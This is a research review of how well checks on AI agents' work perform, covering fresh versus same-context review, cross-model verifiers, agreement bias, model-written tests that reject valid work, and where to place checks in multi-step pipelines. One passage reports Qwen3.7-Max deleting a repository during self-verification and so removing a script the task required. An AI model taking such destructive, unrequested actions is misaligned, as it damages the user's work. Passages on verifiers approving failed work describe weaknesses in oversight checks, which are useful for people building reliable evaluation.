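In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that it had written, each with five planted errors. It reviewed them either in the original conversation or in a fresh one. Reviews in a fresh conversation scored 28.6 on F1, a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were real, while reviews in the original conversation scored 27.1. That difference could easily be due to chance.

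The fresh reviews found 27.1% of the planted errors, compared with 28.3% for reviews in the original conversation, but a larger share of their findings matched a planted error. The fresh reviewer also did not see the original request, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reviewing in a new conversation.

A second review in the original conversation scored 21.7, significantly worse than a fresh review. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) reports the same result from the same data, so it is not independent confirmation.

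Song also tested pairs of reviews. One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh Claude reviews. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52%, which is not significantly lower than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a less capable model, scored no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

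The scoring also raises doubts. A program matched findings to the planted errors partly by Korean keywords, although many of the fresh Claude reviews were in English. It also counted any real error that nobody had planted as a false alarm.

Lu and colleagues provide broader evidence for using a different model as the checker. Their verifiers judged each solution in a separate call, so even a model checking its own work did so in a new context. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own solutions, larger when it checked another model from the same family, and largest when it checked a model from a different family. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers when the solver's solutions resembled their own.

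Part of that pattern may come from the solvers' accuracy. A strong model checking itself has few errors to catch, while the models from other families include weaker ones with more room for improvement. But accuracy would not explain why strong models accepted a larger share of wrong answers when they checked themselves, so the similarity between solver and checker probably matters too.

Dastidar's system repaired 6 files when a small trained model checked Claude Opus's spreadsheets, but only 2 when Opus checked its own. This comparison comes from a single run, and the small model had been trained for exactly this job. Dastidar did not test an untrained model from another company, which would have helped separate the effect of the checker's independence from the effect of its training.

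### Why do verifiers approve failed work?

Models tend to approve the work they check, even when a different model produced it. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) had models judge about 1,300 attempts by agents at web and desktop tasks. All the models were better at recognising successes than failures. Andrade and colleagues call this agreement bias, and it appeared even when the agent and the verifier came from different model families.

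The verifiers often wrote reasoning that justified a failed attempt. On shopping tasks, for example, they approved agents that were supposed to buy the cheapest product but chose the first search result without comparing prices.

Asking the checker several times did not help, because most of its answers tended toward the same verdict. On the web tasks, taking a majority vote raised the share of errors it caught only from 47% to 48%. Limiting the verdict to "success" or "failure" lowered that share to 36%, so an option for partial success seems useful.

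Andrade and colleagues propose a two-step check. First, the model sees only the task and the opening screen, and writes down what a good attempt should involve. It then reads the record of the attempt and judges it against those expectations. The table shows the effect on five verifiers, in percent.

| Verifier | Catch rate, one step | Catch rate, two steps | False-alarm rate, one step | False-alarm rate, two steps |
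|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 65 | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 | 76 | 6 | 12 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning on | 53 | 71 | 8 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64 | 78 | 10 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | 78 | 87 | 14 | 15 |

The catch rate rose by 9 to 25 points, while false alarms rose by at most 6. Some of those false alarms were reasonable objections, because the benchmark's scripts accept an agent that happens to buy the cheapest product without checking that it is the cheapest.

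False alarms also did little damage when the verifier gave feedback to a working web agent. The verifier wrongly objected on 7.4% of tasks, but these objections turned success into failure on only 0.8% of tasks, or about 11% of the false alarms. Correct objections improved the outcome on 10% of tasks.

Verifiers also miss errors because the workflow hides the evidence. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, took cases that a verifier had judged correctly from the full record of an agent's work, hid part of the record, and had the verifier judge the cases again. Verifiers lost 31% of their correct verdicts when the record combined several operations into one or showed only what a sub-agent had returned, and 20% when it left out older history.

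Restoring the hidden parts recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. In subtask workflows, a final verifier may receive only each worker's summary, so it should at least be able to open the underlying record.

When verifiers failed, those told to judge directly mostly gave wrong verdicts, while those told to identify their evidence more often gave no verdict. A missing verdict is usually safer than a wrong one in a workflow that can pass doubtful cases to a person.

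Omissions are hard to notice even when the verifier has the full text. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested six models that can read images, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on flawed chains of reasoning. Both people and models found missing premises harder to spot than contradictions or invented details. Writing down expectations first may help, because it gives the verifier a list to compare with the work.

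### Why do model-written tests reject good work?

Models tend to make the opposite mistake when they write a checking program. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the instructions and environment for 222 agent tasks and asked them to write programs that accept every valid solution and reject invalid ones. They then ran the programs on 4,993 hidden solutions, including unusual but valid ones and deliberate attempts to cheat.

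Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall result in the main comparison, rejecting 94.6% of invalid solutions and accepting 67.4% of valid ones.

In detailed records for nine of the models, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to a task. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra, about a third of the programs rejected everything. Such a program has a perfect catch rate but doesn't help the workflow separate correct answers from wrong ones, since it sends every answer back for another attempt.

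A single unjustified condition can make a checker reject valid solutions. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra's program listed the tools an agent was allowed to use but left out a permitted read-only query. All nine valid solutions used that query, so the program rejected them all. In a retail task, the program identified office products by a list of keywords that did not include headphones.

Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty programs that the models had tested without finding the problem. For eight of them, the model had tested only solutions that fit its own mistaken condition. For the other eight, it had never seen the program accept a complete valid solution.

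A builder can catch the worst cases by running the checking program on one solution known to be valid and one known to be wrong. To detect a condition that is merely too narrow, the builder also needs valid solutions that do the task differently. Yin and colleagues recommend both tests but did not measure how much they help.

*VerifierBench* shares several authors with Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, who try to prevent such mistakes while the model is writing the program. Their system gives a coding agent three things:

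- a list of the evidence that the program will receive, such as a database before and after the task, with the instruction to trust the database over the agent's own account
- a searchable library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance, law and airline operations, for requirements that the task leaves unstated
- nine principles for writing checks, such as judging results instead of methods and making each comparison as loose as possible while still rejecting wrong solutions

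Zhang and colleagues removed one part at a time to measure the effect of each. The table shows how well the resulting programs agreed with the official verdicts on 58 customer-service tasks, using the model GLM-5.2. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Version | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All three parts | 0.787 |
| Without the evidence list | 0.726 |
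| Without the domain rules | 0.472 |
| Without the writing principles | 0.250 |
| None of the three | 0.563 |

When the model lacked the writing principles, more information made its programs worse, because it turned the extra rules into extra conditions that rejected more correct solutions. With the principles, the same information could prevent a false rejection. In one airline task, plain Claude Code wrote a program that rejected a correct booking with a free bag. With the three parts added, Claude Code found a rule linking the baggage allowance to membership and wrote a program that accepted the booking.

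The size of these effects is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues developed the system partly on the same 58 tasks and ran each version once. The parts also did not help every combination of model and coding tool. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own tool Codex produced better programs on all three execution-scored benchmarks they could compare.

On command-line tasks not used in the design, the three parts raised agreement from 0.336 to 0.465 with GLM-5.2, but the programs still accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Tests written by people can also be too strict. Zhang and colleagues cite a review of 1,699 software tasks in which developers flagged 61% because the tests might reject a valid solution.

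## How much reliability has a final check added?

A final check has usually added less than ten percentage points of accuracy when the workflow could repair the errors the check caught. A check that only rejects results can improve the quality of what users receive more, but it also withholds some correct work. Some studies report larger gains, but their comparisons also include extra attempts, better prompts or finishing a draft.

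### What a filter lets through

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* measures the effect of a check without repair in 229 retail episodes, in which agents changed orders, arranged returns and handled payment disputes in a simulated shop. The verifier ran after each agent had finished and the benchmark had scored the result. It used the same model as the agent, received at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and had no access to the shop's database.

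The score was already fixed, so the check could not change the success rate. That rate was 40.2% in the episodes with a verifier and 37.9% in 235 separate episodes without one, so the 2.3-point gap must have another cause, such as chance. False passes fell from 58.3% to 21.0%, and the verifier's rejections account for nearly all of that drop.

With the check, 61% of the results that users received were right (76 of 124), compared with 41% without it (92 of 223).

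The cost was 16 correct results withheld. Let L be the loss from accepting a wrong result and W the loss from withholding a right one. The check itself cost less than a cent per episode, so it was worth running if

83L > 16W

This holds if a false pass costs more than about a fifth as much as a withheld correct result. The study's own value estimates leave out this trade-off because they count a correct result as a success even if the verifier rejected it. In one of its scenarios, where a correct result is worth $20 and a false pass costs $2, the rejections would save $166 but withhold correct results worth $320. If a false pass cost $200 instead, the rejections would save $16,600.

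How much trouble a rejection causes depends on what happens next. A person may be able to approve the withheld result after a quick look. But a rejection does not undo actions the agent has already taken, such as a refund or a cancellation, so anyone who restarts the task needs to know about them.

The benefit also varied greatly between models. The numbers of rejected results in the table are calculated from the published rates. The last column gives the percentage-point change in the false-pass rate between matched episodes with and without the verifier, with 90% intervals.

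| Model | Episodes | Right before the check | Wrong results rejected | Change in false passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48 | 63% | 2 of 18 | −6 (−17 to +4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 42 | 62% | 6 of 16 | −10 (−26 to +5) |
| GLM-4 Air | 48 | 50% | 15 of 24 | −38 (−52 to −25) |
| Claude Haiku | 10 | 40% | 6 of 6 | −100 (too few episodes) |
| Qwen Turbo | 33 | 12% | 25 of 29 | −70 (−88 to −48) |
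| GLM-4 Flash | 48 | 8% | 29 of 44 | −56 (−71 to −40) |

The verifier rejected only 8 of the 34 wrong results from the two most successful agents, both DeepSeek models, compared with 75 of the 103 from the other four. Even if none of the 16 correct results it wrongly rejected came from the DeepSeek models, the check would have raised the share of correct results among those they accepted from 64% to only 70%. Each model checked its own work, so it is impossible to tell from these data whether the verifier missed more errors because stronger agents make less obvious mistakes or because these two models are lenient judges.

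In a small pilot with airline tasks, the verifier again rejected 61% of wrong results (25 of 41), but also 41% of correct ones (7 of 17). It passed 10 correct results and at most 16 wrong ones. The pilot covered only six tasks, so the actual rate of false rejections could be much closer to the 17% in the retail test.

### What repair adds

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* also tested replacing the final verifier with an evaluation step that includes repair. The success rate was 36.2% with this step and 37.9% without it, and the cost per episode roughly doubled. Weighting each model equally gives a gain of about four points, almost all of it from Claude Haiku, which succeeded in 6 of 13 runs with repair and none of 11 without.

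Coding agents have gained more. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) added 17 kinds of checking, one at a time, to agents running on seven models. The agents worked on selected tasks from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, with three tries per task.

Some designs used a completion gate, which stopped the agent from finishing and prompted it to check its own work again. Others used a critic, a separate model (always Qwen3.7-Plus) that started with a fresh context. The critic could run its own tests in the agent's workspace but could not edit the files. The agent then revised its work based on the critic's findings.

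The table shows the average change in accuracy in percentage points, with the lowest and highest results for any model in brackets. The first row serves as a control because it adds only a request for checking to the initial instructions.

| Design | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start, in the system prompt | +3.3 (−2.4 to +8.0) | +3.9 (−2.3 to +12.6) |
| Gate: run the work and check it | +2.6 (−10.7 to +12.0) | −0.5 (−5.7 to +4.6) |
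| Gate: reject the work early enough to leave time for repair | +6.0 (0.0 to +17.9) | +6.2 (+1.1 to +11.5) |
| Critic sees the task and the changes | +6.9 (−1.2 to +19.0) | +6.6 (0.0 to +17.2) |
| Critic also sees the agent's full record | +9.5 (+4.8 to +15.5) | +3.9 (−3.4 to +16.1) |

The critics outperformed the gates at lower cost. Including revisions, the four critic designs cost 13% to 25% more than the baseline on Terminal-Bench and at most 4% more on SWE-bench. Gates that rejected the agent's work cost about 50% to 75% more. However, the critic was a different model from all seven agents, so its advantage over the gates may come from its separate context, its different knowledge, or both.

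These gains are less certain than they appear from the averages. Most published changes are multiples of about 1.2 points, which implies fewer than 30 tasks per benchmark. A change of a few points for a single model could easily be chance. Averaging over seven models reduces that problem, but every design was compared with the same baseline, so a baseline that scored low by chance would make all of them look better.

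Two Qwen models gained on Terminal-Bench with all 17 designs, and MiniMax-M2.5 gained on SWE-bench with all 17, so these models may respond well to any reminder to check. Whether or not they do, the instruction at the start is a better comparison than the plain baseline. The best critic design beat that instruction by about 6 points on Terminal-Bench and 3 on SWE-bench.

One model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, also accounts for much of the average gain on SWE-bench. It gained 14 to 21 points with the critics. Without that model, the four critic designs averaged gains of about 2 to 5 points.

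Zhang and colleagues also had raters compare versions of 18 visual and interactive products, such as games, without knowing which had been checked. The critic's version won more comparisons than it lost, by 13 to 24 percentage points depending on the design. The instruction at the start gave no such benefit.

Checking can also damage finished work. Qwen3.7-Max passed one Terminal-Bench task when it was not instructed to verify its work. When given that instruction, it deleted a repository so that it could run another test, which removed a script the task required. It tried to rebuild the repository but still failed the task.

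### How much can six spreadsheets establish?

A final check may account for only a small part of a system's improvement, as in Dastidar's spreadsheet study. Claude Opus 4.6 alone solved 80.25% of 400 tasks, while the company's full system, which used the same model to edit the spreadsheets, solved 91.25%. A version with better prompts, tools and self-checking, but without the recalculation loop and its trained verifier, solved 89.75%. The loop and its verifier therefore added 1.5 of the 11.0 percentage points, or six tasks.

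The figure for Claude Opus alone comes from a public leaderboard, where the model ran with a three-line prompt, so much of the other 9.5 points may be due to the poor baseline prompt.

The loop repaired six spreadsheets and broke no correct ones, so it produced a net gain in that run. If the 400 tasks were a random sample of similar work, the 95% interval for the gain would be about 0.6 to 3.2 points. Dastidar warns that differences below about 3 points between runs are too small to interpret.

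Six repairs are even weaker evidence of which verifier is better. If Claude Opus and the small trained model were equally good at checking Opus's spreadsheets, their eight repairs would still split six to two or more unevenly about 29% of the time.

The same system's results on GAIA, the set of general assistant tasks, show that a scoring error can easily hide or create an effect of this size. The company first reported a score of 77.6%, which mixed single attempts with the best of several. Counting one attempt per task lowered the score to 75.2%. The estimated score without the verification loop was about 74%, so the correction reduced the loop's apparent gain from almost 4 points to about 1.

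### What happens after the first complete solution?

Agents that can run commands usually check their work without being told to. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran ten such agents three times on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Three models read the record of each run and marked where the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the official tests.

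On average, 31.9% of first solutions were right, compared with 57.3% of final ones. Agents ran some kind of check on 99.5% of their first solutions. The first round of checks found an error in 61% of the wrong solutions, and the agents later fixed 49% of those. When the first round found no error, the solution was right only 52% of the time.

The table shows four of the agents, in percent.

| Agent | First solution right | Final solution right | Wrong first solutions detected | Detected errors fixed | Right when checks found no error |
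|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0 | 26.6 | 70 | 24 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 40.6 | 77.2 | 49 | 68 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2 | 77.5 | 58 | 71 | 67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2 | 78.7 | 50 | 75 | 64 |

The stronger agents detected a smaller share of their errors than Qwen3.5-9B did, perhaps because their remaining errors were less obvious. But they fixed about three times as large a share of the errors they detected.

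The average gain of 25.4 points is the difference between agents' first solutions and their finished work. The study had no group that worked without checks, so the gain does not measure how much worse agents would do without them. In one example, an agent wrote a complete mathematical proof, compiled it, and corrected the proof after an error message. Luo and colleagues count the uncompiled proof as the first solution and the compilation as verification. An agent that could not compile its proof might have worked more carefully before writing it down.

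Judging by the rates for each agent, some of the gain also seems to have come after the first round of checks. Multiplying the share of wrong first solutions by the shares detected and then fixed gives an average gain of about 18 or 19 points from that round. Most of the other 7 or so points must come from errors that the first round missed and that later checks or further work fixed.

The starting point is also uncertain. The three models marked the first complete solution at exactly the same place in only 74% of the records, and an earlier mark would tend to make the later gain look larger.

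A training experiment by Luo and colleagues measured the effect of better checking more directly. Three Qwen3.5 models each wrote a first solution, then a stronger model took over to check and repair it. The researchers trained the Qwen models only on what the stronger model did after taking over. Final accuracy rose by an average of 12.7 points, of which 7.2 came from improvement after the first solution. Training on checking and repair also improved the first solutions, which accounted for the other 5.5 points.

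### Asking small questions about an answer

Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, tested a checker for agents that research questions on the web. They collected 555 errors from failed runs and sorted them into 13 types, such as relying on the wrong source or drawing a conclusion too early. The checker summarises the agent's work, looks for signs of these errors and writes up to three questions that could expose them, for example whether a source contains a claim. A second agent looks up the answers, and a judge accepts or rejects the original result.

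The researchers compared this method with two simpler ones on 90 answers from an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The counts below correspond to the published percentages.

| Checker | Wrong answers rejected (of 42) | Right answers rejected (of 48) | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that looks nothing up | 6 | 0 | 57% |
| Agent that checks the whole answer | 20 | 3 | 67% |
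| Agent that answers small questions | 30 | 10 | 76% |

Looking things up made the largest difference. An agent that checked the whole answer tended to solve the task again and repeat the original mistakes. Asking it smaller questions instead helped it catch ten more wrong answers but also led it to reject seven more right ones, so correct verdicts rose only from 65 to 68. The smaller questions are most useful when accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one.

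Wan and colleagues then used the checker to repair answers. When it rejected an answer, the agent received feedback and tried again, for up to ten rounds. The table shows the gain in percentage points over the agent's first answer.

| Benchmark | Model | After ten rounds | Best round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, all 165 tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +6.7 | +7.9 |
| GAIA, web tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +11.1 | +12.2 |
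| GAIA, other tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +1.4 | +2.6 |
| GAIA, all tasks | GPT-4.1 | +2.4 | +3.0 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +3.0 | +6.0 |
| BrowseComp | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +4.0 | +5.0 |

The figures after ten rounds are a fairer measure than those from the best round, which the researchers could identify only after scoring the answers. Accuracy tended to peak early. Most successful repairs happened in the first few rounds, while the checker kept rejecting some right answers, which the agent then replaced with wrong ones.

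These gains reflect more than error detection, because the checker also did its own research and could suggest the correct answer in its feedback if it had found one. The agent also got up to ten further attempts. Wan and colleagues did not compare this loop with the same number of unguided attempts or with a vote, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from checking.

The web tasks gained the most, which makes sense for a checker that looks up sources. On XBench-DeepSearch, accuracy fluctuated between 41% and 47% from round to round, so the final gain of 3 points could easily be noise.

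### Removing one part of the check

Some researchers test a complete system by removing one part at a time. *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (2026) reports such a test on 480 examples with the open model InternVL2.5-38B. Removing the critic, another model that looks for errors, lowered the F-score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.5 points. Removing the rule-based checks lowered it by 0.9 points. The largest loss, 3.0 points, came from removing the step that tests each repair before the system accepts it.

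*FactReview* (2026) describes a system that checks the claims in research papers, partly by running the papers' code. On 28 papers with code, removing the code-running step raised the rate of false support (wrongly endorsing a claim) from 6.5% to 8.0%.

Changing how the system reached its verdict had a larger effect. Normally, a program applied fixed rules to the evidence. When a language model received the same rules and assigned the verdict instead, false support rose from 6.8% to 12.4%. A workflow may therefore gain more from coding its acceptance rules than from collecting more evidence.

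A program can help even more when it encodes all the rules of a task. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs of agents on 300 puzzles in which each agent held some of the clues. A rule-based verifier raised GPT-4o's success rate from 51% to 80%, with standard errors of 2 to 3 points.

But that verifier screened four candidate moves at every turn, so the gain does not measure the effect of a final check. The program also did part of the reasoning for solving the puzzle by combining known clues to work out new ones.

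The next table lists results for checks on finished work. The rows use different measures, so a larger gain does not necessarily mean a better method. Gains are in percentage points unless the row gives a before-and-after comparison.

| Source | What changed | Result | Main limit on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* | Verifier rejects retail results | Share of accepted results that are right: 41% to 61% | Withheld 16 of 92 right results |
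| *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* | Evaluation and repair | Success: 37.9% to 36.2% | Different mix of models in the two sets of runs |
| Zhang and colleagues | Critic and repair, Terminal-Bench | +5.9 to +9.5 | Few tasks and a shared baseline |
| Zhang and colleagues | Critic and repair, SWE-bench | +3.9 to +6.6 | One model supplies much of the gain |
| Dastidar | Recalculation, trained verifier and repair | +1.5 | Six tasks, tested by the vendor |
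| Wan and colleagues | Small questions and repeated attempts, GAIA | +2.4 to +6.7 | No comparison with unguided attempts |
| Luo and colleagues | All work after the first complete solution | +14.6 to +36.5 | No group without checks |
| *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* | Critic | +0.5 on the F-score | A small effect on 480 examples |
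| *FactReview* | Running a paper's code | False support: 8.0% to 6.5% | 28 papers |

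## Should work be checked after every step or only at the end?

If a workflow would use the same checker after each step as at the end, a single check at the end is better. Checking every step is worthwhile when the step checks are more accurate than the final check, or when the workflow can redo a rejected step.

An early check can catch an error before later steps build on it, and the repair may involve only one step. A final check can test how all the parts fit together, and because it runs only once, it uses less compute and has fewer chances to reject correct work. For example, a checker that wrongly rejects 10% of correct outputs will raise at least one false alarm in 65% of flawless ten-step runs if it checks every step, compared with 10% if it checks only the final answer.

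### A ten-step example

Suppose each of ten steps succeeds 98% of the time, so the whole task succeeds 81.7% of the time. The checker has a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The workflow fixes 70% of the wrong outputs that the checker rejects, and spoils 30% of the right ones. For one check at the end, Dastidar's repair formula gives

0.817 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.3) + 0.183 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.869

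With a check after every step, the formula applies to each step separately:

0.98 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.3) + 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.959

0.959¹⁰ = 0.658

A single check at the end raises the success rate to 87%, while checking after each of the ten steps lowers it to 66%. Errors are rare at each step, so a step check corrects only 0.8% of outputs and introduces errors into 2.9%. Without step checks, 18% of final results are wrong, so the same checker has many more errors to correct at the end.

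Under this formula, checking after every step is never more reliable than checking only at the end if all four rates are the same in both places. A run with errors in three steps needs three successful repairs with step checks but only one with a final check. A false alarm can also spoil an error-free run at any of ten checks instead of at just one. Even with a checker that never raises false alarms, the success rate is slightly higher when checking at the end (89.4%) than after every step (89.0%).

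In practice the rates often differ. A wrong final answer with three errors is usually harder to fix than one wrong step. The table shows, in percent, how much better the step checks have to be. Rows two to four add one improvement at a time.

| Step checks | Each step right after its check | All ten steps right |
|---|---|---|
| Same checker as at the end | 95.9 | 66 |
| False-alarm rate of 1% | 98.5 | 86 |
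| Catch rate of 90% as well | 99.0 | 90 |
| Fix rate of 90% as well | 99.3 | 93 |
| Original checker, rejected steps redone from scratch | 99.0 | 90 |

Lowering the breakage rate from 30% to 3% would help as much as lowering the false-alarm rate to 1%, because the effect depends only on the product of the two rates.

The result in the last row doesn't require a better checker. A new attempt at one step is right 98% of the time, so a false alarm does little harm. Restarting the whole task after a final rejection succeeds 89% of the time and takes an average of 1.9 extra steps per task instead of 1.1. Like other estimates for retries, these figures are too optimistic if some steps are harder than others.

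The example also gives each error only one chance to be caught. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, analyse a chain in which every check can also catch errors left over from earlier steps. If g is the chance that a step makes a new error, and ρ is the chance that a check removes an error from the step's input, the share m of wrong outputs changes from step t to the next as follows:

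m(t + 1) = g + (1 − g)(1 − ρ) × m(t)

The share settles at g / (g + ρ − gρ). If g is 2% and ρ is 60%, that comes to 3.3%, however long the chain gets. Even with perfect checks, the share stays at 2%, because checking a step's input can't remove an error the step then makes. The last step's output therefore needs its own check. In the model, checks never raise false alarms, and Anand and Singh tested it in simulations rather than on a working pipeline.

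### How far apart should checks be?

A workflow can also check every few steps. Suppose a check is always right and costs as much as v steps, and a rejection sends the workflow back to the last accepted result. If each step fails with probability ε and the workflow checks every k steps, the average cost per accepted step is

(k + v) / (k × (1 − ε)^k)

The work per accepted step is lowest near k = √(v/ε) when errors are rare. With a 2% error rate and a check that takes as much work as one step, the best interval is seven steps. Each accepted step then takes 1.32 times as much work as an unchecked one, compared with 2.04 times for a check after every step and 1.35 times for a check after every ten. If a check takes only a tenth as much work as a step, the best interval is two steps.

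*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact rule for how often to check work and tests it on GPT-6 Astra. Its forecasts identified the best interval between checks at every level of checking overhead tested. A program judged each stretch of work, so the result applies best to tasks where intermediate results are easy to verify automatically.

The timing of checks also matters when people do the checking. In *When Should Users Check?* by Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), 48 people supervised AI agents and repaired their mistakes. They finished 13.54% faster when a timing model chose a few points for them to confirm the work than when they checked only at the end, and 39 of them preferred the intermediate checks. In earlier interviews with eight other people, one said that checking every step would be worse than doing the task without an agent.

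Automated checks can be slow as well. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that checking a single output could take up to 28.9 times as long as producing it and cost up to 53.2 times as much. Their system therefore starts the next steps while the check is still running, and discards the results of those steps if the check changes the output too much. This cut the average time to a fully checked answer by 22% to 49% on three benchmarks.

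### How a false figure disappears into a report

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured what happens to an error that isn't caught early. They built a chain of four agents that answers questions about company finances. A researcher extracts figures from filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns them into a report, and a reviewer checks whether the report is consistent. Each agent after the researcher sees only the text from the agent before it.

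In Singh and Pawar's example, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst uses this figure to calculate an 8.3% increase. The writer attributes the increase to supply-chain problems, and the reviewer approves the report because it contains no contradictions. Singh and Pawar call the four states of such an error raw fact, derived, narrative and invisible.

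To measure the effect, they planted 346 false figures in the researcher's answers to 140 questions, changing amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. GPT-4o then looked for suspicious claims without access to the sources, and a program compared the figures with reference values. The table shows the percentage of planted figures that each detected.

| Text examined | GPT-4o | Program | Either |
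|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0 | 91.9 | 97.7 |
| Analyst's | 60.4 | 73.1 | 84.4 |
| Writer's | 53.2 | 65.0 | 76.3 |
| Reviewer's | 50.9 | 67.1 | 76.3 |

The largest drop came when the analyst turned raw figures into calculations. But some of the decline may be harmless, because a checker cannot find a figure that a later agent has left out. In a second experiment, 39% of the planted figures were missing from the final report even without any checks.

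That experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared three designs. Without checks, 60.7% of the planted figures survived. When a program checked only the final report, 58.4% survived, and when the same program checked after each of the first three agents, 16.2% survived. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method.

The comparison does not support that conclusion, because the two designs differed in more than timing. The final check could only report errors, while the earlier checks marked false figures so that the next agent could correct them. A fair test would also let the workflow correct the report after the final check.

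The earlier checks left a planted error in only 44 of the 140 reports, compared with 112 for the final check. Only 1 of their 266 interventions rejected a correct figure, which matches the worked example's case of very few false alarms. In 87 interventions, however, the next agent dropped the false figure without restoring the right one.

### Does the snowball model hold?

Singh and Pawar describe the spread of an error as a first-order Markov process, in which the chance of moving to the next state depends only on the current state. They estimate that an error has a 24.6% chance of escaping the first check, a 48.3% chance of escaping the second and an 89.3% chance of escaping the third. Multiplying these gives a predicted 10.6% chance that an error escapes all three.

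All three checks missed 23.1% of the 346 figures. The first check missed 85, and the other two caught only about 5 of those. If the checks had missed errors independently, the other two would have caught about 48. All three used the same matching program, so they probably failed on the same figures.

The first experiment also contradicts the assumption, because whether a figure stayed detectable depended on its earlier history as well as its current state. Of the 250 figures detectable in both the analyst's and the writer's text, 248 were still detectable in the reviewer's. Of the 13 detectable in the writer's text but not in the analyst's, only 2 were still detectable in the reviewer's.

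The 89.3% figure includes errors that the workflow had already removed, so it does not mean that a check misses nearly nine in ten errors once they are part of a narrative. Only 24.6% of the planted figures were still in the writer's text. If all of the third check's catches were among these, it caught about 43% of them.

Singh and Pawar recommend putting the first check right after the researcher and the second after the analyst, and dropping the third if money is short. Checking figures before they are used in calculations makes sense, especially if later agents don't have access to the sources. But no run had only the first check, so the value of each check on its own is unknown. The first check flagged 75% of the false figures, yet 70% were still in the analyst's text. Most of those disappeared only at the next step, after the second check had flagged many of them again.

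The sample is large enough to show that the three checks together removed many errors, even though two or three planted figures shared each question. It is weaker evidence about other work, since all the questions concerned finance and every error began at the first step. Singh and Pawar also did not test changes below 5%, which a program that allows for rounding could easily miss.

### Which steps need a check most?

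Ro and colleagues planted faults at every position in more than 100 workflows. Faults in the last step did the most damage to the final answer, followed by faults in the first step. Faults in the middle did the least, because later steps often corrected them. Steps that combined several inputs were more vulnerable.

One rule for placing checks is to check the last step first, then the first step, then the middle steps with the most inputs. This gave higher accuracy than placing the same number of checks randomly or at even intervals. The steps ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, so the results could differ for models that are better at correcting earlier mistakes.

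This ranking differs from Singh and Pawar's advice partly because their reviewer had no sources, so it could rarely correct a false figure. In any workflow, a builder can likewise ask whether a later step would have the information to notice an error.

### Tests written for each subtask

Specifying in advance what each step must produce can make step checks more accurate. Xu and colleagues do this with the planner's tests in their system, VeriMAP. They compared it with a single agent that could use the same tools, a plan without checks, and a plan in which a model judged each output against the subtask's instructions. GPT-4.1 was the single agent and wrote the plans, while GPT-4o mini carried out the steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on questions about news articles and on four sets of coding and mathematics problems.

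| Design | News | Coding (HumanEval) | Hard coding (BigCodeBench-Hard) | School mathematics | Olympiad mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 68.4 | 90.2 | 36.5 | 91.8 | 40.8 |
| Plan without checks | 67.0 | 78.9 | 28.4 | 57.2 | 21.4 |
| Plan with general checks | 77.6 | 89.0 | 28.4 | 87.0 | 29.0 |
| Plan with the planner's tests | 78.2 | 93.9 | 40.5 | 93.6 | 41.2 |
| Planner's tests, no second plan | 75.4 | 91.2 | 31.1 | 89.2 | 32.0 |

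The planner's tests beat the general checks on all five sets, by 0.6 to 12.2 points. The lead over the single agent was smaller on most sets. It was 3 of 74 tasks on the hard coding problems and 2 of 500 on olympiad mathematics. The lead also depended on the planner. With Claude Sonnet 4, the workflow scored 64.6% on the news questions, while the same model working alone scored 84.4%.

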